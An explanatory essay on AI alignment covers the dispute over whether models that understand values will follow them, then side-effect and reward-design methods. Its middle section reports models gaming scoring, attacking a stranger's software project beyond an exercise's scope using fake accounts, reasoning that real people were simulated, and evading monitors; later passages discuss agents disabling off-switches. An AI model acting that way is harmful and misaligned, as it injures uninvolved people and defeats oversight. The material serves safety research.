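The argument resumed when language models began to follow ordinary instructions sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, should lead Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Nate Soares to think alignment is easier than they had expected. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to moral questions and generally did what its users intended rather than what they literally said.

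Barnett read MIRI as having wanted a function that people could consult to learn how good or bad any outcome was. This would take more than understanding human values, since a machine might understand them but lie about them or stay silent, but less than caring about them. He thought GPT-4 was on its way to supplying such a function, about as reliable as an average person's judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes, and he agreed that MIRI had always expected caring to be a separate difficulty. He also said he was not accusing anyone at MIRI of having thought that AI would never understand human values.

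The people Barnett was discussing remember the argument differently. He quotes Soares's impression that people had always assumed an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what it needed to know about value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". Bensinger conceded a narrower point, that he and Yudkowsky had not expected language ability like GPT-4's to arrive before AI could match humans in general science. The dispute also extends to Yudkowsky's 2024 note on his wishes essay, which says the essay's point was how much information human values contain. One LessWrong reviewer of Barnett's post called the note an implausible denial that the essay was a parable about AI.

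The early texts support parts of both accounts. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the Outcome Pump understands nothing, and the wish fails because the user has left most of their values out of it, which fits Yudkowsky's description. The essay also mentions that a person asked to rescue somebody's mother might help or might pretend not to hear, and pretending not to hear means understanding a request without acting on it. In the 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky criticised people who imagine a ghost in the machine, a benevolent spirit that reads its own code and reinterprets it to correct the programmer's mistakes. MIRI therefore did not invent the distinction between knowing and caring as an excuse after language models turned out well.

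Other passages describe machines that fail to understand, such as the golems in Yudkowsky's 2001 book and Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie. Barnett also has good evidence that MIRI expected specification to be hard in its own right. In a 2017 talk, Soares called the sorcerer's apprentice scene in *Fantasia* a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room, and Soares explained that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

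MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, contains both claims within a few sentences of each other. MIRI gives the example of a system that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. It argues that building a system clever enough to work out the intended goal would not be sufficient, because people do not give up contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. It then calls writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". So Barnett is right that MIRI thought both jobs would be hard, but MIRI also never expected understanding to be enough, as it says.

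How much GPT-4 should have changed their minds depends on what the function is for. Barnett describes value identification as specifying a function that a machine can optimise safely. GPT-4 mostly agreed with ordinary people about ordinary outcomes, but a powerful planner would search for whatever outcome the function rated highest, including strange ones that nobody had asked about. Yudkowsky had made this point about his smile recogniser, arguing that even a million training examples might not exclude every molecular smiley an AI could build.

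Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and inconsistent with the 2007 essay, which looks for the missing values in an ordinary human brain. That is a good answer to anyone who wants a perfect moral theory, but a weaker one to the worry about search, because a function can match human judgement on typical cases and still fail on cases that a planner has selected for their high scores. GPT-4's conversations with users did not test for such failures.

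A year later, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, he recalled, people expected designers to give an AI a fixed goal, which it would pursue to its logical extreme. Language models, however, usually carry out instructions as their users meant them. This version of his point is easier to test, and it fits Loosemore's view fairly well, since the systems that learned to follow instructions this way were neural networks with no explicitly stated goal. But Loosemore also expected such a machine to respond when people pointed out that it had gone wrong.

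### What AI systems do with what they know

Early contrary evidence came from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In tests adapted from work by METR and Palisade Research, two groups that evaluate AI models, o3 often gamed the scoring of its tasks, even when instructed not to. This shows disobedience, but by itself it is only weak evidence of what the model understood. To find that out, researchers need to ask a model about an action and also observe whether it takes that action, giving it the same information both times.

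The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after an incident in its own tests. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a security exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI described it in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, using fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI reported no real-world harm.

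In the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without an internet connection. When a task produces more text than a model can handle at once, a summary replaces the earlier record and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and neutralised wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

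They gave the model each edited summary and then either let it continue its task for up to 50 turns, while another program supplied realistic responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. Since the model had the same summary both times, missing information could not explain a difference between its answers and its behavior. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 for each model.

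After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in every run, counting preparation as well as attempts. After the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

When asked, Mythos 5 could infer from the facts that the attack was out of bounds, but those facts did not stop it from attacking. An explicit prohibition mostly did, though it failed in three of 25 runs, a high rate for an order not to attack a stranger. A user also has to think of the prohibition beforehand, which returns them to the position of the person in Yudkowsky's essay who keeps adding clauses to a wish.

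Mythos 5 was the clearest case but not the only one. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in three models, all Anthropic's.

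This behavior resembles that of Bensinger's genie, but the models' written reasoning only partly fits the comparison. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that went on to attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many of the other runs, the model may never have considered whether the attack would cause real harm, even though it could have answered that question correctly.

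When Mythos 5 did address the question, it often reasoned its way to the wrong answer. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of plainly invalid justification that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In the most common, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and took it as a sign that the maintainer was an AI or a planted character, although many human programmers keep such files.

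Some of Mythos 5's justifications began with a correct idea of what the organisers wanted. It argued that no legitimate exercise would require attacking an uninvolved stranger, so this person had to be part of the exercise. That premise should have made the model stop, but the model used it to justify continuing.

Its answers also changed as it worked. In one experiment, the researchers gave it all 16 clarifications and asked about the maintainer after every turn. It said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Lack of ability is a poor explanation, because less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid justifications. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion let the model finish its task, but they could not confirm this without access to the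 training details. In September 2026, after investigating separate incidents, Anthropic had similarly reported that Claude models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

In Mythos 5, the pursuit of the task seems to have distorted the model's knowledge, which neither side of the older dispute had quite described. Bensinger's genie accurately understands what people want but has goals that ignore it, while Loosemore expected a machine's knowledge to correct its goals. Distorted knowledge makes the problem harder to catch by reading a model's reasoning, because a harmful action may appear there as an innocent one. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents.

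The researchers also built 100 simulated security exercises, each with a clearly stated target, to measure how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They examined the reasons models gave when they stopped short.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
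| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Opus 5.5's zero is more reassuring than GPT-5.5's, because Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's priorities might well have carried out the attack.

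These experiments refute the simple form of the objection, that a machine able to understand an instruction will follow it as meant. They do not refute Barnett's claim that language models usually do what their users intend, because the researchers built every scenario around an incident in which a model had not. All the tasks were security exercises, and in the large evaluation each one opened with a record of failed attempts, which may have made the models more likely to take improper routes. The evidence about understanding is also indirect, because answering a question is itself behaviour. Training may have shaped how a model answers questions about harm without much affecting how it acts 100 steps into a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the gap.

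It is hard to predict from these results how more capable systems will behave. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it did. However, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently if it had believed them. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models behaved better because they were better aligned or because they were better at recognizing when they were being tested.

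## What can a system do without a model of its user's preferences?

Levels 0, 1 and 2 of the hierarchy leave most of the judgement to the user. A system at these levels has no model of why the doctor wants the cancer cured, so it cannot fill a gap in the request by working out what the doctor would prefer. It can still propose a plan, which the doctor can refuse.

In Arbital's account, the search for a safe plan includes a check in which the user must ask further questions to confirm that the plan is acceptable. This check matters more when the system knows less about people.

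### Level 0: a task and nothing else

A Level 0 system represents its task and the part of the world where the task takes place. For the cancer request, it needs a test of whether the tumour is gone and a model of the body good enough to predict what a drug or a scalpel will do. It might learn the test from labelled scans. It searches for a plan that passes the test and shows that plan to the doctor. The system may accurately predict that the patient will die, but it has no more reason to mention the death than any other detail it predicts, such as the temperature of the operating theatre.

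The doctor therefore has to check every effect of the plan. If the doctor rejects a plan because the patient would bleed to death, the system can offer another in which the patient suffocates. This is like adding clauses to the wish in the burning-building story, except that the doctor only has to recognise a bad plan, not foresee it.

Christiano argued, in the discussion beneath Arbital's page on task-directed AGI, that a machine that needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. The people might need advice from other AI systems, which would have to consult people in turn, and the effort could grow exponentially. Yudkowsky proposed giving people fewer things to check. He thought a machine that avoids unnecessary effects and reports large ones would probably be much easier to build than one that predicts harm so well that nobody needs to check.

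Asking the user questions can also save work, because the doctor can answer them before the system has a complete plan. Park, Donahue and Raghavan observe in *When to Ask a Question* that people often leave details out of their requests to generative AI and rely on it to infer them from what it knows about users in general. A Level 0 system has no such knowledge, so it would have to notice every missing detail and ask about it. In the experiments in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the small language-model agents learned from training on negative examples to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant, which suggests that systems do not acquire this skill automatically.

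A system that asks its user what to do may bias its questions. Yudkowsky points out in *User manipulation* that a machine built to follow instructions will by default predict more success if its instructions are easier. It therefore has a reason to phrase its questions so that the user gives it an easier job.

### Low impact

Another way to protect the patient is to build a system that changes as little as possible while doing its task. Dario Amodei and colleagues argued for this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) on the grounds that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. Likewise, most ways of disturbing a living patient in a working hospital would make things worse.

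Limiting a system's impact is attractive because it might avoid the need to specify human values. According to Arbital's *Low impact*, deciding which things in the world must not change is as complicated as human values, whereas "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that a machine could learn from a manageable number of examples. Nobody had managed to write that core down, and the page mostly describes failed attempts.

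Suppose the system is penalized for the number of things its plan affects. Every action, even switching a transistor, slightly influences everything its effects can ever reach. All plans then have the same, maximum impact, so the penalty doesn't change which one the system picks. This failure might not show up during training. The system might then have a crude model of the world in which most actions leave most things unaffected, so the penalty would appear to work until the model improved.

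A system's impact could be measured by how far each atom moves from where it would have been if the system had done nothing, but chaos makes this measure unreliable. If any action at all rearranges next year's weather, causing a hurricane on purpose doesn't increase the system's measured impact.

A system asked to cure cancer, but designed to leave the world as it found it, could offset the lower death rate by killing a corresponding number of other people. Its builders might exempt all consequences of a successful cure, but that would also exempt the damage from a cure that replicates and consumes the biosphere. Exempting only the welcome consequences would require the value judgements that the measure was meant to avoid.

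Stuart Armstrong, who made several early proposals in this area, found a loophole involving two machines. When each would finish the job if the other stopped, each can calculate that its own contribution changes almost nothing, though together they may change a lot.

Even an imperfect measure could help with vetting. The system could sort the effects of its plan by size and report the largest to its operators. A doctor with an hour to spare would do much better with that list than with a complete forecast in no particular order.

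### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed measuring impact by how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve other goals. They worked in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The designer supplies a reward *R* for the task and a set of auxiliary rewards, *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, which need have nothing to do with it. In state *s*, the penalty for action *a* is:

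Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing for one step. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the system could collect under auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The system then maximises:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

Scale(*s*) is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), so that the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. The number λ sets how cautious the system is.

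A made-up example shows how this might protect the patient. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every day the patient is well, with each day worth 0.996 times as much as the day before. Curing the patient today is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. Doing nothing today is worth 249, because the system could still provide the cure tomorrow, and killing the patient is worth 0. The penalty is 1 for the cure and 249 for the fatal plan, and each is divided by 249, the value of doing nothing. If both plans earn a task reward of 1 for destroying the tumour and λ is 0.67, the cure scores about 0.997 and the fatal plan scores 0.33.

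That example isn't a fair test, because somebody chose an auxiliary goal about the patient's health. Turner and his co-authors instead used random goals, 30 by default, and tested the method on five small grid games, each with a different possible side effect. One version of the agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the game, while the "model-free" version looked only one step ahead.

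| Game | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary learner | Model-free version | Planning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to be smashed | Passes | Passes | Passes |
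| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In experiments by Turner and colleagues, preserving the ability to achieve as few as five random goals was enough for an agent to avoid harmful side effects. They took this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. A crate stuck in a corner makes most goals harder to achieve, so an agent can avoid pushing it there without knowing its designer's goal.

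The details of the penalty mattered a lot. One variant compared each result with a world in which the agent had never acted. Under this penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the conveyor belt, much like the machine that kills people to restore the death rate. Under a variant that penalised only losses of ability, the agent disabled its off-switch, because an agent that stays on can do more than one that has been shut down.

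The model-free version also failed to stop the agent from disabling its off-switch, for the same reason that the cure incurred only a small penalty in the invented case. If the goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and doing nothing is worth 249, since the agent could still disable it on the next step. Looking nine steps ahead fixes this, because an agent that did nothing would be off by then. But it also heavily penalizes saving a patient who would otherwise die within those nine steps, because the formula counts the rescue as a large change, just as it does the agent avoiding shutdown.

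λ is also hard to set. In these games, reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1 and the agent gets 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is above 1, it never finishes. Doing nothing is also not always a safe baseline, since a surgeon who stops halfway through an operation can harm the patient.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved the method from games with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions. It used a single auxiliary reward, which the program generated from its own random exploration. On three of four tasks, the agent caused 27.8%, 39% and 63% as many side effects as an ordinary learner. On the fourth, it caused about three quarters as many, and a crude penalty for changing the board did better. When the method's own penalty was strong enough, the agent stopped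 moving. The method also did nothing to prevent serious mistakes during training.

These results are good for a method with no information about what counts as damage, but a hospital could not accept 27.8% of the usual accidents from a system powerful enough to need such a safeguard. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concluded that the early results were promising for some kinds of side effect but that important problems remained unsolved.

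Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the form of the penalty but replaced the auxiliary goals with small language models that score each proposed action for qualities such as harm and honesty. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of the safest action available. Its weight, λ, goes up after a violation and down otherwise, so nobody has to guess it in advance. In one text adventure with ethical choices, the rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, while the reward stayed about the same.

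Overman and Bayati warn that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The genie argument was about such catastrophes. Their scorers also rely on a good deal of knowledge about what people consider important. The 2019 method did not use that knowledge, so the newer one has moved from Level 0 of the hierarchy towards Level 1.

### Conservative concepts and mild optimisation

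The doctor might teach the system what a cure is by showing it examples. The simplest rule that fits them could be "no tumour on the scan", but a dead patient could also meet that rule. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes that the system look for a simple rule that also admits as few cases as possible. If a user says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no to 4, 14 and 28, the simplest rule is "odd numbers", while a more conservative one is "prime numbers between 3 and 19". A conservative idea of a cure might require a living patient who has recovered in roughly the way earlier patients did.

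This saves the doctor from having to think of every bad case. A system that learns from counterexamples may have to be shown many poisons before it rules them out, whereas a conservative system stays close to the good examples, none of which was poisonous. When choosing plans, the system would likewise prefer an established operation to a swarm of tiny machines. If the machines seemed much better, it would flag their use for the doctor to check.

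People would want a superhuman medical system mainly for treatments that nobody has tried. A conservative system would flag those treatments, which are the ones the doctor is least able to judge. Arbital also warns that a powerful enough search might find a dangerous plan that still counts as conservative.

Mild optimisation limits how hard a system searches for better plans. A mild system asked to paint one car pink paints it and stops. Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why a limited task isn't enough to produce this behaviour. Even if a second pink car is worth nothing, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing one pink car beats a plan with a 0.999 chance, so the system can always use more resources to raise its chance of success. Telling it to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance removes this incentive but still permits extreme plans. Low impact alone doesn't solve the problem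 either, since the system may go to extremes to reduce its impact score.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is one attempted remedy. It picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the outcomes that could ordinarily occur, rather than always taking the best option, so it makes any particular outcome at most 100 times as likely as it was before. If one plan in a million is a disaster that gets the highest score, a maximiser will always choose it, but this quantilizer will choose it at most once in 10,000 times. The drawback is that it is also unlikely to produce very good outcomes that were already improbable, such as a new cure.

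Arbital describes stability as the main unsolved problem, because a mild system could minimise its own effort by building a second machine that optimises as hard as it can. A quantilizer's rule offers some protection against this, since it discourages narrowing the future that much.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives theoretical support to the general idea of holding back. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. With a modest amount of information, a sufficiently limited agent can still improve on the present. The result for limited agents agrees with Yudkowsky's earlier exemption for genies of little power.

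### Level 1: a list of things that matter

A Level 1 system also has some information about what people consider important. To reach the plan in Arbital's example, it predicts that cutting out the tumour will open blood vessels and that the blood loss will harm the patient, so before the doctor sees the plan, it adds a step to seal the vessels.

The system has a list of significant things, perhaps with a note of which direction is usually better for each, but no ranking of outcomes. Suppose one operation offers a 90% chance of survival but destroys the patient's voice, while another offers 80% and spares it. If survival and speech are both on the list, the system can warn the doctor that the choice affects both, but it cannot choose an operation because the list doesn't specify whether keeping the voice is worth a ten-percentage-point lower chance of survival.

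The list is also much smaller than a complete ranking of outcomes. If ten things can each go well or badly, there are 1,024 possible outcomes. The list needs ten entries, but the ranking has to settle 523,776 comparisons between pairs of outcomes. Ten weights would be enough to produce the ranking if the values of the ten things added up, but often they don't. An extra year of life, for example, may be worth more or less depending on how much pain comes with it.

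The list works as a blacklist, so it fails when something important is missing from it. A system that gains a new ability may affect things that nobody thought to include. In the discussion beneath *Low impact*, one participant objected that people need not spell out every prohibition if the system has enough information to predict their judgements. Another doubted that anyone could teach a machine the whole category of things to avoid, with or without an explicit list.

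### What better plans do for the person checking them

The list's main benefit is that the doctor sees fewer bad plans. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the system draws its plans independently of one another and of the doctor's blind spots, and the doctor accepts every good plan and 5% of the bad ones.

Suppose 2% of plans at Level 0 are good. Out of 1,000 plans, the doctor accepts all 20 good ones and 49 of the 980 bad ones. About 71% of the accepted plans are bad, even though the doctor rejects 19 out of 20 bad ones. Now suppose a Level 1 list removes 940 of the bad plans before the doctor sees them, leaving 20 good plans and 40 bad ones. The doctor accepts the 20 good plans and two of the bad ones, so about 9% of the accepted plans are bad. The doctor would also look at fewer than three plans on average before accepting one, instead of between 14 and 15.

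To do as well without the list, the doctor would have to cut the rate of accepting bad plans from 5% to about 0.2%. Adding a second doctor with the same error rate would lower the share of bad plans to about 11%, but only if the two doctors' mistakes were unrelated. Yudkowsky, replying to Christiano on Arbital, expected people's mistakes to be correlated, so that several checks could all miss the same thing.

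The list may also omit the same harms that the doctor overlooks. Bleeding is on the list and the doctor knows about it, so the list may mostly remove plans that the doctor would have rejected anyway. In the worst case, the 40 bad plans that remain are all among the 49 that the doctor would have accepted.

| Case | Good plans shown | Bad plans shown | Bad plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are bad |
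|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 20 | 980 | 49 | 71% |
| Level 1, unrelated blind spots | 20 | 40 | 2 | 9% |
| Level 1, identical blind spots | 20 | 40 | 40 | 67% |

In the worst case, the list saves the doctor a lot of reading but adds hardly any safety. A useful list would cover what doctors tend to miss, but such a list is harder to write than one covering what they already watch for.

The calculation is even less reliable if the system searches for plans likely to pass, because the doctor's 5% error rate describes bad plans drawn at random. If the system can predict the doctor's verdict and shows only plans that will get a yes, the doctor accepts every bad plan it shows. Of the original 1,000 plans, 69 would pass, and 49 of those are bad. If the system picks the one most likely to destroy the tumour, it may well pick a bad plan, since a plan that need not spare the patient has more ways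 to destroy a tumour. A more thorough search makes this more likely, while the doctor's error rate on random plans stays at 5%.

Yudkowsky raised this problem with Christiano's proposal for machines that do what people would approve of. He expected such a machine to find a plan that its user would mistakenly approve and that would kill them. Christiano thought a trained classifier could identify most of the instructions people would strongly object to. But he agreed that something might go wrong if the system optimised its plans to get past the classifier, and said it should never do so.

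They therefore agreed, at least, that builders should not include a prediction of the doctor's approval in the score, though the list can help to generate plans. Arbital suggests a similar precaution for the whole hierarchy, in which the system uses its understanding of people only to flag problems in plans that came from elsewhere. This separation may be hard to maintain, because builders who retrain the system on the doctor's past vetoes are training it to get approval, even if they don't mean to.

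After a long run of good plans, the doctor may also stop reading carefully or skip the check altogether, a risk Arbital calls the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency". Yudkowsky worried that people would do this when the system was right 99% of the time (one bad plan in 100) rather than 99.999999% (one in 100 million). The 5% error rate in the illustration assumes the doctor is still paying attention.

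### Level 2: what the doctor expects

Any list will leave something out, but a Level 2 system can catch some of the omissions by comparing its own forecast with what it thinks the doctor expects. For example, it might predict that the drug it has chosen will wear away the patient's fingerprints, and see that this is missing from what it thinks the doctor expects.

| | If nobody acts | System's forecast | Doctor's expectation |
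|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | Grows | Disappears | Disappears |
| Hair | Stays | Falls out | Falls out |
| Fingerprints | Stay | Wear away | Stay |
| Back pain | Continues | Continues | Stops |

An impact measure compares the forecast with what would happen if nobody acted. It would report the changes to the tumour and the hair, which the doctor already knows about, and might rank the fingerprints too low to mention. It would not report the back pain, because the plan leaves it unchanged. A Level 1 list of medically important things probably doesn't include fingerprints. Comparing the forecast with the doctor's expectation picks out only the fingerprints and the back pain. The doctor can then warn the patient about fingerprint scanners, or reconsider the treatment if its main purpose was to relieve the pain.

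The comparison needs a model of human beliefs because the system has no other way to predict what will surprise the doctor. The doctor could write down some expectations in advance, but only the ones that came to mind, and fingerprints probably hadn't. The model has to include what the doctor takes for granted, such as that patients will still have their fingerprints when they leave hospital.

The system also has to leave most details out of its report. Its forecast may differ from the doctor's in millions of ways, down to the position of each blood cell. If it uses its Level 1 list to decide which details to report, it will again omit the fingerprints. A better rule might be to report a result only if the doctor would have bet heavily against it. This would exclude the positions of blood cells, which nobody has firm expectations about, but include the loss of fingerprints, since most people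 would bet on keeping them. Even then, the system would have to express its forecast in terms the doctor understands, which is a separate problem.

Some surprises would still occur. If the system and the doctor make the same wrong prediction, there is no difference to report. If the system wrongly assumes the doctor knows about a dangerous interaction between two drugs, it does not warn the doctor. If its builders penalise it for every surprise, it can improve its score by changing what the doctor expects, perhaps with a long, vague warning that technically covers everything.

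The comparison also doesn't help a doctor who correctly predicts the outcome of a bad choice. If the doctor already knows that the operation will destroy the patient's voice, the system has no surprise to report. A Level 1 list may remind the doctor that speech matters, but neither the list nor the comparison would lead the system to recommend the operation that spares the voice, even if the patient sings for a living.

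## What changes when the system models its user's preferences?

A Level 3 system could recommend the operation that spares the singer's voice. Its psychological model of the doctor lets it infer that someone who wants the singer to have a good life might accept a lower chance of survival to save the voice. Levels 4 and 5 build on the same model to predict what people would want if they knew more.

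### Level 3: the request as evidence

Arbital describes the Level 3 model as one that predicts users' behaviour and so gives information about their preferences. The doctor's request is also behaviour, so the system can infer which purposes would have produced it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system considers two possible preferences behind a doctor's request to "cure this patient's cancer". The doctor may want the patient to be healthier, or may want a body without a tumour for a research study. Based on what it has read about doctors, the system starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of health. A doctor who cared about health would phrase the request this way half the time. A doctor who wanted a body to study would do so one time in twenty, since "remove the tumour" would be enough. The wording is therefore ten times as likely if the doctor cares about health, which raises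 the odds to 9,990 to 1. Most of the system's confidence comes from what it already knew about doctors rather than from the wording.

A system that has inferred the purpose of a request can serve that purpose in ways the request doesn't cover. Suppose nobody can remove a tumour without killing the patient, but a daily pill would stop it growing for decades. A system that accepts only plans that lead to a clean scan would reject the pill, while a Level 3 system would suggest it. But a mistake in the system's model of the user's preferences can now cause it to deviate from a request that was exactly right.

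### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gave part of this idea a mathematical form. It proposed that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. But the robot also meets lava, which Alice never considered, and a robot that simply maximises her reward may drive into it.

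The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. Call Alice's written reward the proxy, and let *w* be one candidate for what she really wants. Then:

P(*w* | proxy, training environment) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β × *T*(*w*)) / *Z*(*w*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(*w*) is the candidate's probability before the robot sees the proxy. *T*(*w*) is the candidate's score for the behaviour the proxy produces in the training environment. The number β is higher for a more skilful designer. *Z*(*w*) sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, so a candidate doesn't gain just by scoring all behaviour highly.

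If Alice loved grass, a reward that keeps the robot off it would have been a poor choice, so the robot gives a low probability to candidate rewards that favor grass. But the training environment contains no lava, so candidates that differ only about lava have the same *T*(*w*) and the same *Z*(*w*), and the robot stays exactly as unsure about lava as before.

Uncertainty about the value of lava isn't enough to keep a robot out of it. Suppose a short cut through the lava saves 3 points, and the robot assigns equal probability to the lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The short cut gains 3 points on average, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot plan for the worst of the possible values, under which the short cut loses 7 points.

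Inverse Reward Design tested its method on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs than one that followed the proxy reward literally. When some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, the robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The results held up when Alice, the robot's designer, based her reward directly on those measurements, but every method struggled when she based it on a classifier's guesses about the terrain.

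The doctor's request is much like Alice's reward. A doctor normally has in mind cancer treatments that the patient is supposed to survive, and among those, "no tumour" and "no tumour in a living patient" lead to the same choice of treatment. A system that reasoned this way would conclude that the request leaves open whether the patient may die, and would avoid fatal plans without knowing that people dislike dying. In that respect the method falls short of Level 3, where the system would know what people think of death and lava. A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the remedy to be asking the designer further questions.

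Two papers extended the method the following year. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) let a designer write a separate reward for each training environment instead of finding one that worked in all of them. The robot then combined these rewards as independent evidence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) kept the original assumption about designers and the requirement that a reward be a weighted sum of features, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed as a key limitation.

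A reward that a system infers from people's choices is still an estimate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* classes such a reward as a proxy, so the paper's warning about capable agents that maximise proxies applies here too.

### Reading too much into an instruction

People also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually assumes that some are not, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their method to this kind of inference. A doctor who doesn't mention the patient's voice may have decided that it matters less than survival, or may not have thought of it.

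In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether a robot that learns a goal by watching a person is safer assuming that the person is "literal" or "pedagogic". A literal person just does the task well, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach the robot. The paper calls a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is watching. Both robots try to infer the person's goal, so the literal robot has little in common with the literal genie.

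In their illustration, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the chance that grass is allowed to one in three. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, concludes that grass is forbidden, which is far too strong if the person was just walking.

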